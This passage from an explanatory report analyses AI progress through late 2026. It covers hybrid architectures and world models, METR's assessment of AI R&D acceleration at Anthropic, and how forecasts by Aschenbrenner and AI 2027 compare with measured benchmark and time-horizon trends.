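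Long contexts and saved notes provide much of the benefit of continual learning without changing any weights, so developers have had less reason to risk changing them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes efficient million-token contexts as a foundation for later work on "online learning". Pathway says its models learn from experience, but there are no published comparisons at the scale of the leading models. Continual learning is still in development, though linear-attention layers already contain a limited form of it.

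### World models and JEPA

A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, often given an action. Start-ups train them on video, games or robot data and hope to use them to plan physical actions. General Intuition, for example, trains models on game clips labelled with the player's actions, according to *World Models*, an essay De Witte co-wrote with the company.

Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks read digits in 1989, proposed a version called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel spends much of its effort on details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. JEPA avoids this by first converting both the present and the future scene into lists of numbers. It then predicts the second list from the first:

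error = distance between the predicted list and the actual list

The network can omit the leaves from its lists if they don't help. But it could also reach an error of zero by giving every scene the same list, so the training method needs a way to prevent that.

JEPA is hard to compare directly with language models because they predict different things. How well a system forecasts the motion of a ball is weak evidence of how it would handle a bug report. JEPA also does not necessarily replace the transformer as a network, since the parts that encode scenes and make predictions can be transformers.

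De Witte reports that investors in world models have put $1.03 billion into LeCun's company, AMI, and $1 billion into Fei-Fei Li's World Labs. AMI was still researching and building, and had announced no product or timetable, according to *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, a report in the newspaper Okaz. World Labs offers Marble, which generates scenes that users can explore. World models are a separate line of work, still too early in development to count as either rejected or absorbed.

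### Whether a hybrid is a new design

The proposals that reached the leading models were adopted as components. A developer can replace some layers, keep the rest, and stop if the results get worse. Moonshot changed Kimi K3 this way in November 2026, in post-training, instead of pretraining a new model. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how the successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69 linear-attention layers and changes the other 24 from full to sparse attention.

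Kimi K3 is still a transformer if the defining feature is that tokens can look up other tokens directly, and so are the other ten models on Tan and colleagues' list. It is not one if a transformer must have no recurrence, as Vaswani and colleagues presented it in 2017. The measure of design continuity used for the earlier cases does not depend on which definition is chosen. By that measure, the move to hybrids has been continuous, because layers can change a few at a time and working models exist at many points between full attention and pure Mamba. The end result would still look like a new design to someone who had seen only GPT-2.

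A component absorbed into an existing design can also go on to replace part of it. Attention was added to recurrent translation networks in 2014, and three years later the transformer dropped the recurrence. Recurrent layers could now displace attention in the same way, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Jamba, a hybrid from 2024, already had seven recurrent (Mamba) layers for each attention layer, while the later Kimi K3 has about three, so the share of attention has not fallen steadily.

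### Why challengers struggle

A new design, even a better one, starts without the fast code that engineers have spent years writing to run transformers on graphics processors. It also lacks two other advantages that Moudgil and colleagues point to: the accumulated knowledge of how to train transformers and the many trained transformers that anyone can download.

Some proposed replacements, such as Mamba-2 in its matrix form and block diffusion, are designed to suit existing hardware. Wang and colleagues note that an Nvidia H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. An ordinary model serving eight users at once does only about eight operations per byte, so most of the chip's computing power is idle. Writing blocks of 32 tokens raises the number of operations per byte to as many as 256. This makes block diffusion better suited to existing hardware than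 an ordinary model, at least for writing.

A second obstacle is that results from small models often fail to carry over to large ones, as DeepSeek found with hyper-connections. A transformer carries a single stream of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to the stream. Hyper-connections widen this into several streams, which a learned table mixes at every layer. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that training often became unstable in networks with many layers. If the mixing enlarged the numbers by 5% per layer, they would be 1.3 times as large after 6 layers but 19 times as large after 60. DeepSeek prevented this growth by allowing no negative entries in the table and making every row and column add up to 1. It then used the method in a model with 1.6 trillion weights.

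Small tests can also underrate a new design, as very small runs would have underrated the transformer. Supporters can reasonably say that a poor result at small scale is inconclusive, but they could say the same of a design that never works.

Few organizations can afford the full-scale test that would settle the question. Wang and colleagues used about 136,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, and trained each model in their main comparison with at most 10^20 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 200,000 times as many. A company that pretrains its next flagship model with an unproven design risks wasting the entire run, whereas a hybrid design limits the loss if the new layers perform poorly.

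The cheapest way to address this problem is to convert an existing transformer. Moudgil and colleagues' method transfers what a trained transformer has learned to a Mamba model, without a second full pretraining run. But the converted model mostly shows how much of the transformer's ability a new design can preserve. Only training from scratch can show whether the design would learn more than a transformer from the same data and compute. Moonshot could risk training Kimi K3 from scratch because it had first tried the hybrid at 48 billion weights.

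## Faster progress at Anthropic after October 2025

Anthropic announced no new kind of model between October 2025 and October 2026, yet its models seem to have improved about twice as fast as before. METR published this estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of work at the company. The evidence that progress sped up is fairly good, but it is much less clear how much it sped up or how much of the speedup AI itself caused. Outsiders can't rule out an unannounced design change, because Anthropic does not publish its designs and removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress from the public version of the report.

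### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR staff had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held some 15 interviews. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in each kind of training, figures on training efficiency and headcount, and internal surveys on AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

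In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR's conclusions did depend on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

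Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend but have to trust METR's judgement on much of the rest. METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret the removed evidence. Bot Mutiny also reports that one of them had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work.

### How METR got 1.9

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

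METR's overall judgement also draws on the evidence that Anthropic removed. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The index estimate is sensitive to how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny gives a range from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 across the alternatives.

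Some of the models behind the estimate have never been on sale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. They matter because they came after Claude Mythos Preview, the spring 2026 model whose high scores started an argument about whether progress was speeding up.

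### A jump at Mythos Preview or a steeper line

One strong model can make a year's progress look faster even if the underlying rate hasn't changed. Suppose an index has been rising by 1 point a month and stands at 100 in October 2025. On that trend, it would reach 106 six months later. The table shows three ways it could reach 112 instead.

| Months after October 2025 | Old trend | Level jump in month 6 | Slope doubles in month 0 | Rate keeps rising |
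|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 103 | 103 | 106 | 105 |
| 6 | 106 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 9 | 109 | 115 | 118 | 121 |
| 12 | 112 | 118 | 124 | 132 |

A straight line fitted to all five results in the level-jump column rises by 1.6 points a month. An analyst using this line would report that progress had become 1.6 times as fast, although the index rose at its old pace before and after the jump. The error shrinks as more results come in. The fitted rate is 1.8 points a month with results up to month 9, 1.6 with results up to month 12, and about 1.2 after a second year. If the slope had really doubled, the fitted rate would stay at 2 points a month.

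In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a level jump, in which progress stepped up once at Mythos and otherwise kept its old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off gain, later models should have improved from its level at the old rate, and including them should have lowered the estimate, but the estimate rose. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's tests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

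This is good evidence against a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but it comes from very few models, and the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is much smaller than the width of the confidence interval. The results would also fit a second jump at one of the unreleased models. If such jumps keep coming more often than before, the rate of progress has risen for forecasting purposes. Epoch AI tests trends by how well each one predicts later results, and that test would need another year of models to settle the question.

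Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised the possibility that the strong results of early 2026 came instead from an unusually large increase in training compute that no company could repeat. METR, which had the compute figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

### The earlier rate as a baseline

An acceleration of 1.9 times is a ratio, so it can also be high because the earlier rate was low. METR names this as one way its estimate could be wrong. If Anthropic's recent rate is measured correctly, an earlier rate 36% higher would lower the ratio to 1.4.

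Bot Mutiny reports that METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early results may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the later rise was a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make comparing them with Anthropic misleading.

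Public data for the whole field show much less acceleration. Epoch AI's index of the best models began rising faster in 2024, then followed a nearly straight line until mid-2026. This is consistent with METR, because a company can speed up while catching up with the leaders, and the public index leaves out models that outsiders haven't tested. But the claim of a doubling applies to one company and depends partly on models that outsiders can't try.

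### Well-specified tasks and other work

AECI is built from benchmarks, which mostly contain tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so scores could start rising twice as fast while other abilities improve at the old pace. *When AI builds itself* describes a gap of this kind in Anthropic's own research. By June 2026 Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it was still much worse at choosing goals.

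METR says it is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly defined work. It says its estimate may be too high because of the focus on checkable tasks. It also says AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, which could make the estimate too low.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the figure very uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast, Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress at the old rate each year. By METR's guess, 0.8 of the extra year comes from using AI and 0.2 from everything else, so without AI the company would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

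When compute grows steadily, the equation from Ho and colleagues gives a steeper trend only if methods improve faster or each increase in compute adds more capability. A new method that works better at larger scale, as the transformer did, could have the second effect without any help from AI.

Doubling the total rate of progress also takes more than doubling the rate at which methods improve. If half of the earlier progress came from growing compute and half from better methods, methods would have to improve three times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Similarly, METR would have expected diminishing returns and the dependence on compute to prevent a clear acceleration unless other inputs grew remarkably.

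Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than this. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If half of the time needed to produce a new model goes into training runs that can't be shortened, making all the other work 12 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.85 times as fast.

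METR had already objected to such a survey in its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Controlled experiments, by contrast, can understate the speed-up from AI. In its February 2026 update on its studies of programmers, METR said that some developers and tasks drop out of the experiment, and that the true speed-up could be much higher among them.

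Code output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) asked what this implies for a researcher's total output, since coding is only part of the job. The conversion needs a model of how coding combines with other work. In a standard one from economics, the two multiply:

research output = code^a × other work^(1−a)

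Here, a is the share of a researcher's time spent coding. In this model, the best division of time doesn't depend on how fast coding becomes, so the amount of other work stays the same and eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^a.

| Share of time spent coding | Same code quality | Twice as many lines for the same function |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| One third | 2.0 | 1.6 |
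| One fifth | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone at least doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, and says he got this result from every model he considered. He assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as one from before 2025, and that code has not become more verbose. The last column shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Even if he is right, the figure is for researchers' output, and the company's overall progress also depends on how much compute is available for experiments.

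*My picture of the present in AI* gave a more cautious estimate of the speed-up in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI, about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times shortly before the announcement of Mythos. On all this evidence, AI assistance probably contributed a good deal to the acceleration. The 80% figure depends on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### Anthropic's own estimates

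Anthropic had given the public lower figures. In its August 2026 risk report, it acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. According to Mowshowitz, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more.

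Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase be plausibly due to AI and not to other inputs. In early November, Anthropic said in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agrees that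 they posed little catastrophic risk.

The main estimates from Anthropic and METR all lie between about 1.5 and 2, so the disagreement is narrower than the different answers suggest. By METR's numbers, AI would account for a factor of about 1.8 if the total is 2. Whether that crosses the policy's threshold depends on whether AI must cause the whole doubling or just most of it. A low baseline would also matter, because the policy compares against the fastest earlier rate. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands on the threshold.

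### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

If AI assistance speeds up research, better models should speed it up further. In July 2026 METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models when this feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself. That depends on whether each new model speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, since researchers find the easiest ones first.

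Suppose each step up the index needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. If each step also makes research 1.2 times as fast, the next one takes 1.25 times as long, and progress slows down even though AI is helping. If each step doubles the speed of research, the next one takes only 0.75 times as long. If the first step took 12 months, the next three would then take 9 months, just under 7 and about 5. At that rate, an infinite number of steps would take 48 months in total, which is impossible, so some limit would have to stop the process before then.

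METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and the compute available for training and experiments, and found no evidence of one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in the result. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI still helped mainly as an assistant, with only early signs that it could do important work alone.

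Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. In the first table, a compounding acceleration would look like the last column, where the rate keeps rising, and a steady benefit from AI assistance would look like the column where the rate doubles once. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently. The two columns are only 3 points apart in month 9 but 8 points apart in month 12, so the models released or tested in 2027 will be much better evidence of whether the acceleration is compounding than the three from the summer and autumn of 2026.

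## GPT-4 in 2023, the systems of late 2026 and the forecasts for 2027

Two widely read forecasts named 2027 as the year AI might take over AI research. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extended the trends that had led from GPT-2 to GPT-4. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, added new designs and a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Much of both forecasts can now be checked. On tasks that a computer can grade, models have improved about as much since GPT-4 as they did between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and possibly more. But in day-to-day research at OpenAI, agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

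### GPT-4 beside the systems of late 2026

By late November 2026 the newest leading models included GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini Neon, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. The table mostly uses slightly older models, for which more results are available.

| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Strongest systems of late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer, details undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown |
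| Training compute | Undisclosed, estimated at 2 × 10^25 operations | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Longest input | 8,192 tokens, or 32,768 in a limited version | About 1 million tokens (Kimi K3) | Degree |
| Training stages | Pretraining, then human feedback | Also reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Kind |
| Test-time compute | Usually a short answer | Long written reasoning before and between actions | Kind |
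| Tools at release | None | Search, code, files, screens | Kind |
| Unsupervised work | One reply | Up to weeks of coding in a test | Kind |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | Degree |
| ECI | 125.8 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | Degree |
| Individual benchmark | 86.4% on MMLU | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 (GPT-6 Astra, standard harness) | Not comparable |

The table uses Kimi K3's input length because its developer published the design. As the last row shows, a single benchmark is little help for comparing models across this period. GPT-4 already scored near the maximum on MMLU, a set of exam questions, while even the best model of March 2026 scored only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

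The coding test in the table is MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models work alone for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines. The best model scored 56%. GPT-4 could not have worked alone for a week at its release because it had no way to act on anything.

The four rows marked "kind" describe additions. Developers kept pretraining and human feedback, added reinforcement learning, and connected the model to tools. Each addition had an earlier, weaker version. For example, GPT-3 browsed the web in 2021, and GPT-4 Turbo could fix some bugs once researchers put it in a loop. The endpoints therefore differ in kind, even though developers got from one to the other in small steps. The networks are undisclosed, however, and could have changed more than this suggests.

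### Eight doublings and 41 points

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | – |
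| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The ECI values come from several editions of the index, and Epoch AI notes that new results can slightly shift the scores of older models.

The time horizon grew by a factor of at least 274, or about eight doublings, in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview. In its original paper, METR estimated GPT-2's time horizon at about two seconds, so the horizon grew by a factor of about 100, or nearly seven doublings, in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. By this measure, the later jump was larger and faster.

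The doublings may not all represent the same amount of progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

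| Gain | Doublings between 2 and 30 minutes | Other doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 to Mythos Preview | 3.1 | at least 5.0 | at least 8.1 |

If we leave out the doublings in the easy stretch and count all the others equally, the two jumps are about the same size. This correction is crude, but it removes the later period's apparent lead.

Both ends of the measurement are also uncertain. METR (2026) cut its estimate of GPT-4's time horizon by 35% in January. Without that cut, GPT-4 would start at 5.4 minutes and the later gain would be 0.6 doublings smaller. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that for METR's longest tasks, the time a human would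 need is more often guessed than measured.

METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published this update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. MIT Technology Review covered the update and reported that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

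The ECI also gives a rough estimate of the newest models' time horizons. It rose by about 4 points for each doubling of the time horizon between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 3 points between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. At those rates, GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 would correspond to a time horizon of 80 to 150 hours, or two to four working weeks, though this range is converted from the ECI rather than measured in a test.

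### How long each model led

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, counts 17 changes of leader since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median lead in that period lasted about seven weeks. The best score rose by about 35 points over those changes, an average of about two points per change.

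GPT-4 led for a long time partly because it was strong and partly because its competitors needed time to catch up. The later leads are too short to rank models with any confidence. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3 points and Claude Fable 5 161.0, with uncertainty intervals about 11 points wide, so either model could be ahead.

Frequent changes of leader by small margins also hide larger steps at individual companies. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the best score among Anthropic's public models by 2.8 points in November 2025. Opus 4.6 added 5.9 points ten weeks later, when the trend for the whole field would have predicted fewer than 3. The next three releases in Epoch AI's table added 0.8, 2.0 and 2.7. Someone who used only Anthropic's models would have noticed a jump in February 2026. That jump looks much smaller on a chart of the best model from any company, because GPT-5.2 Pro had already reached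 154.7 in December.

### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

Benchmarks may exaggerate how far AI has come. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real work than METR's tasks do, and that the gap is growing. He says the time horizon at 80% reliability in OpenAI's data grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend predicted.

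OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks at the company on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough calculation from these four numbers gives very different growth rates depending on the reliability required. It uses the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draws METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month. The 50% time horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, which is only a little slower than the recent trend on METR's tasks. On the same curves, the 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

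The curve got flatter because success improved more on long tasks than on short ones. Progress therefore looks slower at the 80% success rate Naam chose than it would at 50%. Both results are imprecise, especially the one at 80%, which requires extending the curves well below the shortest tasks in the table. The tasks may also have changed, since researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some progress.

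Naam's other claim, about the level, holds up better. A 50% time horizon of around two hours is a small fraction of the 80 to 150 hours estimated for Astra from the ECI. Part of the difference arises because METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or freelancer would. Someone who already knows the codebase might finish the same job in a quarter of the time. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

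METR's November update supports the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Around the same time, Mowshowitz reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If the proof holds up, it is far beyond anything GPT-4 offered. Yet models still can't design an evaluation that METR wants to use, so how far they have come since 2023 depends heavily on how easy the work is to check.

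### Aschenbrenner's forecast of another GPT-4-sized jump

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that progress from 2023 to 2027 would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He thought a second jump of that size could lead to AGI, and he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

His arithmetic uses orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The abstract for a seminar with him, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), gives the rates. Training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms contribute another half. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of 3.2, so over four years each source multiplies effective compute by 100:

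100 from compute × 100 from algorithms = 10,000

Aschenbrenner estimated the total at three to six orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", which means removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He thought that giving a chatbot long-term memory, tools and time to think would turn it into an agent.

| Part | Forecast, 2023 to 2027 | Evidence by late 2026 |
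|---|---|---|
| Training compute | × 100 | × 3 for GPT-5 and × 25 for Grok 4 in 2025, then undisclosed |
| Algorithms | × 100 | Estimates from × 6 to × 1,300 |
| Unhobbling | Tools, test-time compute, memory | Tools and test-time compute, with limited memory |

Aschenbrenner's trend line puts training compute at about 15 times GPT-4's by the summer of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels as speculative, place xAI's Grok 4 above that line and GPT-5 far below it. The line reaches 2 × 10^27 operations in March 2027. Epoch AI's table has no estimates for the closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether any company is close to that level.

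His estimate for algorithms is even harder to check, because researchers disagree about how fast methods improve. Patel and Han's estimate of a 1.57-fold improvement a year would give a factor of 6 over four years. The rates in Ho and colleagues' two studies would give factors of about 60 and 1,300. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, scores 149.7 on the ECI, almost the same as GPT-5, with an estimated seventh of its compute. It also used about half as much compute as GPT-4, which scored 24 points lower. DeepSeek may have benefited from the work of companies ahead of it, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute could be badly wrong, but reductions in compute on this scale are compatible with his forecast.

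Part of the saving, however, belongs under unhobbling, the removal of a limit on the model. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training improved models roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would have. An analyst could count that gain as a better algorithm or as unhobbling, but counting it as both would overstate the total.

Aschenbrenner did not quantify unhobbling, the part of his forecast that he got most clearly right. Developers added tool use and test-time compute within about a year of his essay. Memory has advanced less and mostly consists of saved notes and summaries.

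He also expected models to use far more thinking time. *Tracking AI Progress* reproduces his scale, on which hundreds of tokens correspond to a few minutes of human work, tens of thousands to half a working day, and millions to several months. Models could write millions of tokens long before they could do months of work. At 50 tokens per second, an agent writes over 4 million tokens in a day. The useful length of a run depends on whether the model can keep correcting its mistakes, which a token count doesn't measure.

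The overall jump has arrived by some measures, but more of it came from post-training and less from size than his arithmetic suggests. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps. GPT-4.5, which probably had one of the largest pretraining runs of its time, scored 137.6 on the ECI. The earlier o1, probably built on a smaller pretrained model, had already scored 142.7.

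A jump as large as the earlier one also wouldn't establish that the result is AGI. The comparison with schoolchildren puts ability on a single scale. A system that helps prove theorems but can't design a useful evaluation doesn't fit at any one point on that scale.

### New designs in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario in which AI first automates coding, then speeds up research enough to produce superintelligence by the end of 2027. In early 2027 of the scenario, a model starts passing its internal numbers back to itself as a form of memory, so it no longer has to write all its reasoning as text. It also keeps learning almost continuously rather than finishing its training before release.

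Neither was due by late 2026, so neither prediction has failed. Publicly known designs have only partial versions of either, such as the looped layers and linear-attention memories in some open models. Leading models still do most of their long reasoning in writing.

One test weakly suggests that GPT-6 Astra does more hidden reasoning than GPT-5.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra answered at least 98% of questions correctly on 10 of 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. It improved most on puzzles that need several steps in a row. A new kind of memory could explain this improvement, but so could a deeper or better-trained transformer, and OpenAI hasn't said which it built.

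### How the scenario's authors graded its pace

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with what happened. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
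| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The average covers very uneven results. The score on SWE-bench Verified started at 72% and rose only 2.5 of the 13 points that the scenario predicted, while revenue was slightly ahead of its prediction. The average also depends on the weighting. If each prediction counts equally, instead of each category, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors prefer the lower figure.

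The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends on whether progress is compared with the April 2025 forecasting model or with the published curve, which mistakenly showed faster progress than the model predicted. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the model, but at 66% of the pace of the published curve.

The authors also thought that no company had carried out a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though they were very unsure. Most of their descriptions held up better than their numerical forecasts. They correctly predicted that assistants for ordering food or filling in spreadsheets would struggle to find users while coding agents changed programming.

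The scenario came out in April 2025 and put the final acceleration 21 to 33 months later, between January and December 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would take 32 to 51 months and fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would fall between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Both calculations assume a constant pace. In February the authors expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved their own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

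### The claim that AI research is ahead of the scenario

In November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. They concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without the use of AI in research. METR's figures give the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. This puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although benchmarks and other measurable items had been running behind it.

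Both grades can be right, because a company may get more help from AI than the scenario expected at a given level of ability. But the February grade combines many public figures, while the November grade depends on METR's uncertain and partly redacted findings about a single company. METR's range for the total speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3. At the same 80%, AI's contribution would be between 1.24 and 2.6, so the scenario could be well ahead of reality or well behind it.

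The AI Futures team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it. The team gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

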